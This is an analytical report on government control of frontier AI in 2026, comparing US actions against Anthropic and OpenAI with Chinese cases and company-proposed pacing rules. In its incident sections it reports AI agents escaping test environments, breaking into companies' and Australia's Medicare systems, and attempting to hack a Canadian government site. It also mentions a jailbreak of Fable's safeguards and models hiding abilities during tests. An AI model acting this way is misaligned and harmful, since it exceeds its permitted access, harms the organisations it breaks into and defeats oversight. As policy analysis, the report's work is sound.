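From the start, Anthropic had limited Mythos to a group of partners who would use it to find and fix security flaws. In late April the White House asked the company not to expand access further, partly because the model could help hackers and partly because Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve both the government and new customers. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, by the journalist Shakeel Hashim, points out that the request had no specific legal authority and that there was no threshold for when such a request was justified. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the result an improvised licensing regime.

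Anthropic could in theory have refused, but it had just learned how a bad relationship with the administration could harm it, so the request carried some pressure. The change was also small, because the company was already choosing its customers carefully.

The government intervened again on 12 June with an order under export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use. American export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even within the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company switched both models off for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly check every user's nationality.

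The government acted after a "trusted partner" reported a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards to reach the abilities of Mythos. Gold identifies the partner as Amazon in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Anthropic said the jailbreaks were simple and that other publicly available models had similar weaknesses. If so, the order removed one route to dangerous help and left others open. It would still have made sense if Fable was much more capable than those models, because the same weakness can do more harm in a more capable model.

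On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but his statement did not include the criteria Fable had to meet. Gold says the work on Mythos dealt with undisclosed risks. Anthropic may have strengthened its safeguards, in which case the government steered the model's design, or officials may have tested the model and found the danger smaller than they feared. An outsider cannot tell which happened, and the two would be very different kinds of control.

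At about the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the initial launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. According to CNA, its chief executive, Sam Altman, thought extensive safety testing was reasonable but disliked "the government picking the customers". The order against Anthropic probably made OpenAI more willing to agree, since it had just shown what could happen to a model that officials considered unsafe. OpenAI also had its own interest in avoiding an accident, so it might have done something similar without being asked.

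### Rules for companies, discretion for officials

The administration has since formalized these interventions further, though much of the system is still voluntary. Officials now use classified benchmarks to test frontier models before release, under the arrangement that Chesterman described, and in September leading companies signed the White House accord on internal controls. An article for the Cato Institute criticizes these measures for defining the companies' duties much better than the government's. It asks which agency judges whether a company has kept its word, and what counts as failure.

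On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It has 120 days to report, until about 1 February 2027. Under its charter, it will review how the government learns about hacks and other incidents and recommend improvements under existing powers, but leave industry as the main manager of risks (Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*). Clayton had already rejected a pause in AI development and said that consumer protection and product liability laws could deal with the harms (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*). By Edelman's test, the task force does not yet require any company to do anything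 differently.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can require companies to hand over documents. News of its inquiry into AI companies came a day after the accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). In October it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The subpoenas cover documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing material and privacy policies, and the commission reportedly plans to question the companies' top executives (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). The inquiry followed several cases in which the companies' AI agents had escaped tests or broken into other organisations' systems.

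An FTC inquiry has a firmer legal footing than a phone call from the White House, and a company can ask a court to reject an excessive demand. But the commission's power over companies that deceive consumers is of little use if a company never promised that its agents would stay inside a test environment. The commission would then have to rely on the ban on unfair practices and argue that the experiment itself was unfair to consumers, which is harder. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice-chair of Clayton's task force, which wants the companies he is investigating to stay ahead of foreign rivals. The inquiry had led to no penalty by late November.

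### Ant Group and Didi

The Chinese government faces fewer legal obstacles, and its best-known confrontations took place before the current AI boom. Ant Group owned the payment app Alipay and arranged loans to hundreds of millions of people. By mid-2020 it had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer credit, but it kept only about 2 per cent of its loans on its own books. Ant used its software to choose the borrowers, while banks supplied most of the money and would bear most of the losses.

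In October 2020 the securities regulator approved Ant's plan to raise about $34 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which would have been the largest share sale in history. Three days later the company's founder, Jack Ma, gave a speech accusing Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops. On 2 November four regulators summoned him and two of Ant's executives, and officials published draft rules that would make online lenders provide at least 30 per cent of the money for loans they made jointly with banks. The next day, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, citing the meeting and the change in regulation.

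The draft rule would have been very expensive for Ant. If all of its consumer credit had counted as joint loans, its own share would have gone from

0.02 × 1.7 trillion = 34 billion yuan

to

0.30 × 1.7 trillion = 510 billion yuan

Many foreign commentators concluded that Beijing was punishing Ma for the speech. The timing supports that conclusion, but regulators were already worried about Ant's lending before he spoke, and a lender that puts up only 2 per cent of the money it lends would worry regulators in any country. Chinese officials may have had both motives, as American officials may have had with Anthropic.

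Regulators went well beyond a veto. They made Ant move its consumer loans into a licensed finance company with much more capital and bring the whole group under financial supervision. In January 2023 Ma gave up control of the company, and in July regulators fined the group about 7 billion yuan. Ant still ran one of the world's largest payment systems, but its lending business had changed. The new policy applied to all comparable Chinese lenders, so it is hard to say how much Ant would have changed without it. But Ant had been about to sell shares based on its old lending model, so it probably would not have changed that model voluntarily.

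Chinese regulators acted against Didi only after it had listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021, although they had reportedly urged it to wait. On 2 July the Cyberspace Administration of China opened a security review and stopped Didi from registering new users, and two days later it told app stores to remove the app. A Didi executive denied that the company had handed Chinese data to the United States. Under pressure from Beijing, Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022.

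A month later the regulator fined Didi just over 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, for breaking data laws. The regulator said Didi had collected about 12 million screenshots from users' phones and 107 million records of passengers' faces, and had stored almost 58 million drivers' identity numbers without encryption. It also claimed to have found threats to national security, which it refused to describe. Didi accepted the decision and promised to correct its practices. In January 2023 it could register new users again.

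Beijing got Didi delisted and fined, and presumably made it handle data more carefully. But it had failed to prevent the listing, and Didi remained China's largest ride-hailing company despite 18 months without new customers. Existing users could keep the app on their phones, and drivers had good reason to stay where the passengers were. As Hughes's work on momentum would suggest, even a government that can remove an app in two days has trouble replacing a network that people use every day.

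The wider campaign had effects that Beijing does not seem to have wanted. Investors came to see Chinese technology companies as politically risky, and the companies' market value fell by more than a trillion dollars, though Covid lockdowns and a property crisis caused some of the fall. By 2023 officials were publicly promising to support private business, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs. The Chinese state could quickly humble any one of these entrepreneurs, but it still needed them to invest. Lindblom thought this dependence was a feature of market economies rather than of democracies.

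### Chinese rules for chatbots

Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public generative AI capable of influencing public opinion have had to assess its security and register it with the authorities. By the end of 2024, companies had registered about 300 services. The rules govern release more than development because they exempt models that a company uses only internally or for research.

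A Chinese technical standard from 2024 sets out the political requirements in unusually specific terms. A developer should keep at least 2,000 test questions covering forbidden content, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers should pass. The model should also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions on a separate list of those it is not supposed to answer. Chinese chatbots generally will not answer questions about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, while American chatbots readily do.

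That comes close to the case that would refute the veto thesis. The state chose a property that companies had no commercial reason to build, Chinese companies built it in, and comparable companies elsewhere did not. The policy shaped the design of the models, because developers had to filter training data, write tests and train models to pass them, although a critic could call it another ban since it mostly concerns what a model must not say. The state has been less successful at keeping the censorship in place abroad. The American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model retrained to answer the forbidden questions about a month after DeepSeek published the model's weights in January 2025.

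### Stopping and steering

| Case | Stop | Slow | Steer | Decide who uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic | No | No | Not Anthropic; others unclear | Yes, in defence work |
| Request about Mythos | No | Its spread | No sign | Yes |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | For nearly three weeks | Briefly | Unknown | Yes |
| Request about GPT-5.6 | No | Its launch | No sign | Yes, at first |
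| Ant Group | The share sale | Its lending | Yes | Partly |
| Didi | New registrations for 18 months | Its growth | Its data practices | New users only |

These ratings are judgements, especially those for steering. The American cases are strongest in the last column. The government decided who could use a model, sometimes overnight, without visibly changing the next model. None of its actions stopped Anthropic or OpenAI from training new models, and officials showed no wish to stop them.

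China's better record on steering companies may have less to do with dictatorship than it seems. Beijing followed its orders to Ant with licences, capital requirements and years of supervision, all of which American banking regulators routinely use. The June order on Fable lasted less than three weeks and left no published standard that the next developer could follow. Companies need to be told what to build before they can change their products as a government wants, though they can obey an order to stop without understanding the reason for it.

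The table also leaves out companies that gave in quietly. Google changed its terms for the Pentagon without a public ultimatum, and outsiders don't know how many launches developers have altered after talking privately with officials. If there were many, the American government has influenced companies more than the table shows.

### The case for discretion

The best argument for letting the executive act freely is the one Trump and Hegseth made, that an elected commander-in-chief, not technology executives, should decide how the military fights. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the argument more carefully for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He accepts that courts may review claims about national security and that a company may criticise the government and refuse its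 business, but he objects that a military planner cannot rely on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

The need for speed and secrecy also supports the case. Congress could not have passed a law about Fable in the days after Amazon's report, and publishing the details of the jailbreak would have taught others to use it. Hashim disliked how the White House handled Mythos but agreed that private companies should not decide alone who gets such a model.

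These arguments justify a temporary order better than they justify an unlimited power. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael would use export controls and other tools against companies that did not cooperate with the government. Cooperation is not a safety standard, because a company could cooperate by fixing a jailbreak or by dropping a lawful contract term that an official disliked. The Cato Institute's article warns that a future president could use the same powers against a model that seemed too "woke". It also warns that a company has little to challenge in court if officials don't have to publish criteria or reasons.

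It slightly overstates the point, since Anthropic challenged its exclusion in court and won part of what it wanted. Export controls are harder to fight because Congress has exempted them from the usual rules that let judges strike down arbitrary agency decisions. That leaves a company mainly with constitutional claims. An official who wants to avoid another ruling like Judge Lin's therefore has a reason to prefer export controls next time.

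Published criteria alone would not make the power democratic. China's rules for chatbots contain exact percentages, but Chinese citizens can't vote out the people who wrote them. American voters can remove the president, but they can't tell whether the June order protected them if they never learn what was wrong with Fable or what Anthropic did about it.

Congress could make emergency orders less arbitrary while keeping most of their speed. An order could lapse after thirty days unless officials defended it before a judge, in a closed hearing if necessary, and officials could publish their reasons once the flaw was fixed. The June order would have fallen well within that limit. The word "manipulate" also needs a narrower definition. If the D.C. Circuit leaves its September ruling in place, the Pentagon can exclude almost any software supplier whose terms it dislikes, unless the Supreme Court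 or Congress narrows the law.

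## What governments know about frontier AI, and who sets its pace

The US government acted against Fable in June only after Amazon told it about a way around the model's safeguards. If Amazon had not reported it, officials would have had the same legal powers but no reason to use them. In other incidents in 2026, officials took much longer to find out.

### From incident to notice

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI system gained access to a system belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. A parliamentary hearing followed in October.

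Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the access. The company took 44 to 74 days to notice it, depending on which day in August it did so, and then 10 to 40 days to report it. A reporting deadline can shorten only the time after discovery. Under a 72-hour rule like the one in New York's new law, the Australian government would still have waited at least 47 days. To learn sooner, it would have had to detect the access itself or make developers monitor their systems more closely.

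For most other incidents, only the date of the public announcement is known, and the company may have told officials privately before then. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several. On 18 September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google announced that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test of its hacking ability in May, at least 110 days earlier. Anthropic announced on 30 July that it had found three break-ins by reviewing 141,000 past test runs. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, noticed an intrusion itself about a week before OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible.

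These cases were discovered when a company searched its records, a newspaper asked questions or a victim noticed something wrong. KTVU doesn't credit a government with any of the discoveries, but the list is short, and a security service that spotted an intrusion might keep it secret.

Even a government that notices an attack may not learn who is behind it. In September, Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. The attempts resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but Transluce would not confidently attribute them to the company. OpenAI's records might show whether its agents were responsible, but outsiders can only judge by the similarity.

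Public bodies can find problems themselves if they get access early enough. In 2025 OpenAI gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI's staff found security flaws that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and their attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of learning of them. This was a test and the Medicare case was a real incident, so the two delays aren't strictly comparable. CAISI's staff could find the flaws only because OpenAI had given them access.

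### Two testing institutes

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes around the time of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Within two years both governments had renamed their institutes, which kept testing models. The next big summit in the series, in 2025, was about "AI Action", and Chesterman writes that many who attended found it more like a trade show.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI |
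|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff in 2025 | Considerably fewer |
| Public money | About £66 million a year in 2025 | Up to $10 million from Congress for 2024 |
| Legal right to inspect a developer's model | None | None |
| Access to unreleased models | By agreement with the developer | By agreement with the developer |

These figures predate the incidents of 2026, and the American centre in particular may have grown since, but it would have to grow a great deal to match the companies. The $81 billion that Anthropic raised in November would fund the British institute for about 900 years, though Anthropic spends much of its money on computing power and an institute doesn't have to train frontier models. Staff numbers are a fairer comparison. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to safety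 and security work and plans to add more than 100 others. Those reassignments would outnumber the British institute's technical staff of 2025, if it had close to 100.

An institute with few staff can still do good work if it chooses its tests well, but the lack of a legal right to inspect is harder to overcome. The institutes could test Kimi K3, a Chinese model, without asking anyone because its weights were public. To test a closed model, they need the developer's consent, and a developer that dislikes a test can refuse it or offer less time.

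A legal right would not be enough by itself. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) points out that a regulator can demand transparency and still be unable to tell whether a system is transparent. For example, a company might comply fully with the law by handing over a complete description of how its model was trained, while nobody at the agency could predict what the model would do next week. The British institute has nearly the opposite problem, since it employs people who can run difficult tests but has no power to require them.

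Companies have also invited independent evaluators to see more than the institutes' legal position would allow. Anthropic let METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, review internal data and interview staff. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought AI was responsible for much of the increase. A government that wants to control the pace of AI needs such estimates regularly from every developer. *Being Against Handoverism*, by the blogger thezvi, says Apollo Research, another evaluator, has called on the government to get reports on how far companies have automated their research.

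Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomes the promise but says the companies have not given full access, partly to protect trade secrets. He also notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another as its main policy. An official who reads only the legal one could misunderstand how the company makes decisions. There may be innocent reasons for having two documents, since a legal filing exposes a company to penalties.

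### Who decided to slow down

The US government ordered the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The other main pauses and delays from September onwards were the companies' own decisions.

| Date in 2026 | What the company held back | Who decided | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | OpenAI | Time for safety and security work |
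| September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Its researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour |
| Announced 30 November | General release of new frontier models | Anthropic | Safeguards had to catch up, especially in detecting misuse |
| Announced 30 November | Training of its next model, from November to January | Anthropic | Better security and alignment |
| Announced 30 November | Use of a new frontier model in AI research for its first 14 days | Anthropic | A trial of a limit on self-improvement |

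It is hard to know how far fear of the government influenced these decisions. Amodei says that no incident prompted the training delay. OpenAI paused in September, during a summer and autumn of break-ins, when a company that carried on as before could expect hearings and lawsuits. If that expectation led OpenAI to pause, the state had some influence without issuing an order. Even then, the companies set the pace, because no official chose the length of a pause or the conditions for ending it.

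A pause at one company may also do little to slow the industry. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile blog post, reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Google had made no promise to wait, and its customers could use the new models while Anthropic's customers waited for better safeguards.

Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's delay. The company's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. One day's trading proves very little, especially for a company that had been listed for less than two weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that its value had already fallen from about $2 trillion on its first day to around $1.3 trillion. Still, the rise is some evidence against the claim that the market would immediately punish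 a company for slowing down.

### What a delay is worth

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would give up half of it. He adds that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

Lifland (2026) gets a much smaller number in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI research paused as soon as possible. The group's model predicts that the training delay will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic is postponing one training run while its other research continues, so most of the progress goes on. Both men could be right, since a six-week delay may cost a company a good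 deal in sales without much changing when dangerous AI arrives.

The 14-day wait may achieve more, though it looks less impressive. If Anthropic kept it up while AI takes over AI research, Lifland's model predicts that AI would fully automate that research about two weeks later than it otherwise would, and become able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. That assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he admits is generous. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

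A simple calculation helps to explain why the effect depends on how useful the new model is. During the wait, researchers go on using the old model, so they lose only the extra speed that the new one would have given them. If the wait lasts w days and the new model makes research r times as fast as the old one does, the time lost is

delay = w × (1 − 1/r)

| Research speed with the new model | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
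|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 2.8 days | 18 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 45 days |

The speeds are invented, and the company would lose this time again with each new model. The wait would slow it only a little while AI is a minor help to researchers, but a lot once AI does most of the research. That suits Amodei's purpose of preventing models from building their successors without human involvement, but companies would also be more tempted to cheat just as the rule starts to matter.

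### Two statements on one day

Amodei and the leaders of OpenAI both published proposals on 30 November. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) starts from the view that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices developers and societies make. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might get there first, but says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He doesn't explain how the company would find this out, as thezvi complains, or why outsiders should expect it to stop if it did.

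He therefore asks for a law that would require risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, along with outside testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also impose the waiting period and let the government block training or release if a model's safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. According to Diario TI, a qualified agency such as the American testing centre would set the thresholds, and the essay gives no numbers for them.

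OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, warns that AI might follow human values perfectly and still escape human control, because people could no longer understand it. Altman and Brockman want a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limit could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

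To set the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using *perplexity*, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. If the model gives the words that actually appear the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives them one in five has a perplexity of 5. The measure is precise and easy to compute, but it has problems as a basis for regulation. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Because better models have lower perplexity, a limit would set a minimum score, and a company could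 stay above it while such techniques made its models much more capable. OpenAI has promised to publish its scores, but it calculates them on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

OpenAI's proposal relies on agreement between companies and gives governments no specific role. It doesn't name anyone to verify compliance, and it doesn't set a penalty for breaking the agreement. This is a large gap because the companies rewrote their earlier promises to pause. Amodei's proposal does include an enforcer, but the enforcer would need to know a great deal.

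| Proposed limit | What an official would have to find out |
|---|---|
| Computing power used for AI research | How many chips a company has and what they are doing |
| Waiting period | Which models help with which research, and whether work exempted as safety research really is |
| Capability threshold | What a model can do, including anything it hides during a test |
| Perplexity threshold | How the company calculated its score, and on which text |

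Lifland favours a limit on computing power, while Amodei prefers capability thresholds. Capability thresholds follow the danger more closely, because a model's harmfulness need not match the size of the research programme that produced it. A limit on computing power would be easier to enforce, because inspectors can count chips. Given how little governments currently know about frontier AI, that advantage should probably count for more than Amodei allows. Lifland accepts that a government should be able to block a dangerous model, but expects arguments over every decision because the science of measuring risk is still poor.

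### Why a company would ask for a law

OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow similar standards. This is another example of the race game. Under a law enforced by inspectors, the company would know that its rivals were slowing down too, and its managers could use the law to justify the slowdown to shareholders.

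Amodei has another method for changing his competitors' behavior, the "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says rivals become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. This seems plausible for steps like publishing a risk report, which is a small burden compared with losing a good engineer. It is much less plausible that the method would persuade a company to give up half of a commercial lead, and Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

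thezvi quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who told a reporter that some of the people building AI want an external force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. This is one person's impression, though it fits the incentives.

A less flattering explanation is that established companies want rules that keep others out. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) mentions that people have accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. Freedom Bunker quotes a new version of this accusation from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil. He argues that if the rules cover only companies that can afford large legal teams, those companies will write the rules and shut out competitors. He also complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but never discusses controlling the officials who could switch it off.

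The complaint about officials goes too far, because Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to stop them from blocking models arbitrarily or in secret, though he leaves most of the details open. The charge about the club is stronger, because a small company would lose its exemption as it reached the frontier, when it would probably still be earning far less than Anthropic.

Other parts of the proposal don't fit the charge. A waiting period for models with significantly greater capabilities would first delay whichever company is ahead, while a challenger that is catching up could keep using its weaker models. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he says that obeying a federal law should not protect a company from being sued for harm. A company writing rules purely in its own interest would usually ask for one mild federal law and protection from lawsuits.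 None of this establishes Amodei's motives, and lobbyists could remove the parts inconvenient to companies before any bill passed. If Anthropic opposed the weakened bill, that would be stronger evidence against the charge.

### Chesterman's division of power

In his review of Maas's book, Chesterman objects to the word "we", which appears in the book more than 400 times. When Maas writes that "we" should govern AI well, Chesterman asks who that is. States can regulate markets, restrict chips and punish companies, but a handful of companies decide what to build, how fast, with which safeguards and when to release it. Chesterman sees plenty of power on both sides but little reason for either to use it for a common purpose.

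His example is the Global Digital Compact, which members of the United Nations adopted in 2024. In it, governments committed to making their digital laws comply with international law, but only "called on" companies to respect human rights.

The events of 2026 support him on what companies build and how fast. Anthropic and OpenAI chose when to stop training and will choose when to start again. He is only half right about release, because the June order showed that the American government can take a model off the market within hours. It is less clear who chooses the safeguards, since officials never explained what Anthropic had to change before they lifted the order.

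Chesterman mentions that governments depend on the companies' expertise. The Medicare case suggests that governments depend on the companies even more for basic facts. A state can have every legal power it needs and leave it unused for 84 days because nobody has told it what happened. This may also help explain why export controls have been among the stronger instruments. Officials can restrict a chip without a developer disclosing anything, even if they struggle to track the chip afterwards.

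He is also sceptical of companies that welcome regulation in theory but oppose each actual proposal. Amodei's essay is more specific than most, but it is an outline without thresholds, so it doesn't yet refute him. The companies will face a harder test when a congressional committee proposes a numerical threshold that would delay one of their models.

Chesterman thinks major changes to international institutions require a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, and the United Nations followed the Second. The break-ins of 2026 were alarming but not a crisis on that scale, and the main joint response from the White House and the companies was a voluntary accord. Chesterman allows for exceptions, and cites the Montreal Protocol as proof that governments can sometimes move quickly.

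Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. The company will judge that progress itself, and no public authority has to agree before training begins.
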